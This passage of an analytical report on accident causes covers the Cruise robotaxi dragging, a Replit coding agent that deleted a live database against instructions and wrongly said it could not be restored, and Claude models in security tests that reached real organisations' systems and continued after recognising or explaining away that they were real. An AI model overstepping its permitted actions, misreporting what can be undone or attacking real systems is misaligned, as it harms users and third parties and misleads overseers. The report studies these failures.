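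| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; braking at once would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles per hour and classifies the impact as a side collision |
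| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains why the robotaxi moved again. After a collision, a subsystem would either keep the car stopped or pull it out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this impact as a side collision and tried to pull over. Cruise later added that the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, and that a mapping error had concealed this and contributed to the movement.

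The main fault was that the robotaxi's perception was not good enough for the situation. Its diagnosis relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when its own body partly hid the pedestrian from its lidar. A camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired, found no hardware or software failure.

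Koopman also criticises the plan, which let the robotaxi move a twentieth of a second after stopping, although it had recently been tracking a pedestrian and had lost her. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds and could see that it had hit someone and hear the bumps, but it was already moving. If the specification had required it to wait for them, they could have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis that blocked traffic may have influenced the design. How long a robotaxi should block a street to make sure that nobody is underneath is a question of purpose.

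One internal check did help. When the pedestrian's body resisted the robotaxi's movement and made a front wheel spin, the software responded to the slip by slowing the car to a stop. Otherwise, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check had no information about a person, but it used evidence independent of the mistaken classification.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the robotaxi would have stayed where it was with the updated software. The update corrects the response to one kind of collision but gives little evidence of how the software would respond to kinds nobody has foreseen.

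The sources also have limits. Cruise (2024) filed the main report with a California regulator. The law firm that wrote it was working for Cruise and General Motors. It interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators, and excluded the vehicles' safety from its review. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present the company as favourably as possible. That makes their damaging details, such as the visible legs, easier to believe.

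### Agents that misjudged their situation

AI agents can also act on a false picture of their surroundings. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that it could not restore the data. He disproved this outside the conversation by trying the restore function, which worked. The case is known mainly from posts by Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, not from an investigation.

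Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of its Claude models on security exercises set in fictional networks. The company told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, believed this too, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the internet. In six test runs, models gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations, and for much of that time treated those systems as part of the exercise.

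The models involved responded differently to signs that the systems were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but continued. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then talked itself out of the concern. It took the date on the systems, which was in 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. When outside computers reacted to what it had done, it treated them as scripted actors.
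- An internal research model noticed that the system it had reached was in a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. It concluded that the system was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 had the correct date and used it to support the wrong conclusion. More evidence does not help a system that interprets all of it through the assumption it should be testing. The research model did correct its own understanding of the situation, so self-correction is possible, though Anthropic says that even this model went further than it should have before stopping. The company also cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of models.

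On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It started two days later and by the next day had found all three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

A second model added as a reviewer might not have helped, because with the same instructions it would have started from the same false belief. Testing the network connection before the exercises began would have shown whether the belief was true. The instructions were also an incomplete specification, because they did not limit where the models could search. Anthropic, judging its own product, considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It was discussing an independent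 review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### Whether unsafe requirements cause nearly all software accidents

A blog post by egdaylight quotes Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with Knight, as saying that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She appears to mean written requirements, which this report calls the specification. If she is right, verification can prevent few of these accidents.

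| Case | Program | Specification | Picture of the world | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Worked as specified | Defined landing by load or wheel speed on both legs | Sensors correct; crew misjudged the touchdown | Spoilers and reversers relied on the same legs |
| Ariane 501 | Conversion left unprotected by agreement | Omitted the trajectory; required a shutdown | Assumed that the horizontal bias would stay within range | Both units ran the same software |
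| Cruise | No failure found | Allowed movement before anyone had located the pedestrian | Side collision instead of a person underneath | Diagnosis relied on tracking that had lost her |
| Anthropic | Models pursued the assigned task | Set no limits on where to search | Simulation without internet access | Operators and models held the same false belief |

Ariane 501 supports Leveson's claim well. Warsaw supports it if the braking logic counts as a cause, but the Commission put the crew's decisions first. The other two cases are harder to classify because the systems misread their situation. After any accident, people can write a rule that the specification lacked, such as one requiring Cruise's robotaxi to find the pedestrian before moving. If a missing rule is enough to blame the specification, no accident could count against the claim.

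A fairer test would be to blame the specification only when a system met it and still caused harm. To apply this test, an outsider would need to read the specification, but the published version of Exponent's report leaves out confidential details. Components that learn from examples may not have a full specification.

The blog post quotes the claim without any figures. *Out of Control*, a booklet from the United Kingdom's Health and Safety Executive, analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. It attributed 44 percent mainly to inadequate specification, 21 percent to changes after the system entered service, and 15 percent to design and implementation. Specification was the largest category but far from "virtually all". These figures don't refute Leveson, because the sample is small and not limited to software, and some of the later changes may also have involved bad specifications.

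Faulty programs have clearly contributed to accidents too. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and Leveson's own investigation with Clark Turner found programming errors among the causes. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that bad specifications are a common cause of accidents.

### What accident reports leave uncounted

These cases cannot show how often self-checks fail. Suppose one check catches 9,990 of 10,000 dangerous errors, and another catches none of 10. Each lets ten errors through and may lead to ten accident reports, so someone who reads only the reports could not tell which check was better.

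Successful checks rarely leave such a detailed record. Nobody investigates a flight on which the A320's lock keeps the spoilers closed in the air. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board mentions that human reviewers dealt with "literally thousands" of problems before the launch, but it gives no count of errors that the software caught by itself. The tally of aircraft saved by automatic ground-collision avoidance is an exception.

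Anthropic's review does give a total of 141,006 runs, so the six runs are about one in 23,500. But the reviewers were looking for runs in which a model had reached the internet, and did not count how often models misjudged their situation without doing harm, or had doubts and stopped in time.

Hindsight also makes the decisive mistake look more obvious than it was. Ariane's engineers had seven risky variables to consider, and nobody knew which one mattered until after the explosion. Cruise's staff described the pedestrian's path as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety analysis. That is good advice, but the analysis would produce a long list of unlikely events, and a report on one accident cannot show which other events on the list deserve the same attention.

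The remedies have the same problem. If the A320 had released its spoilers when only one leg was down, flight 2904 might have stopped in time, but that rule could also have let a gust that briefly loaded one leg open them at the wrong moment. An emergency override would carry a similar risk if a crew used it too early. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw asked Airbus only to analyse the possibility of an override. This was sensible, because a single landing provides no data on how often crews would misuse one.
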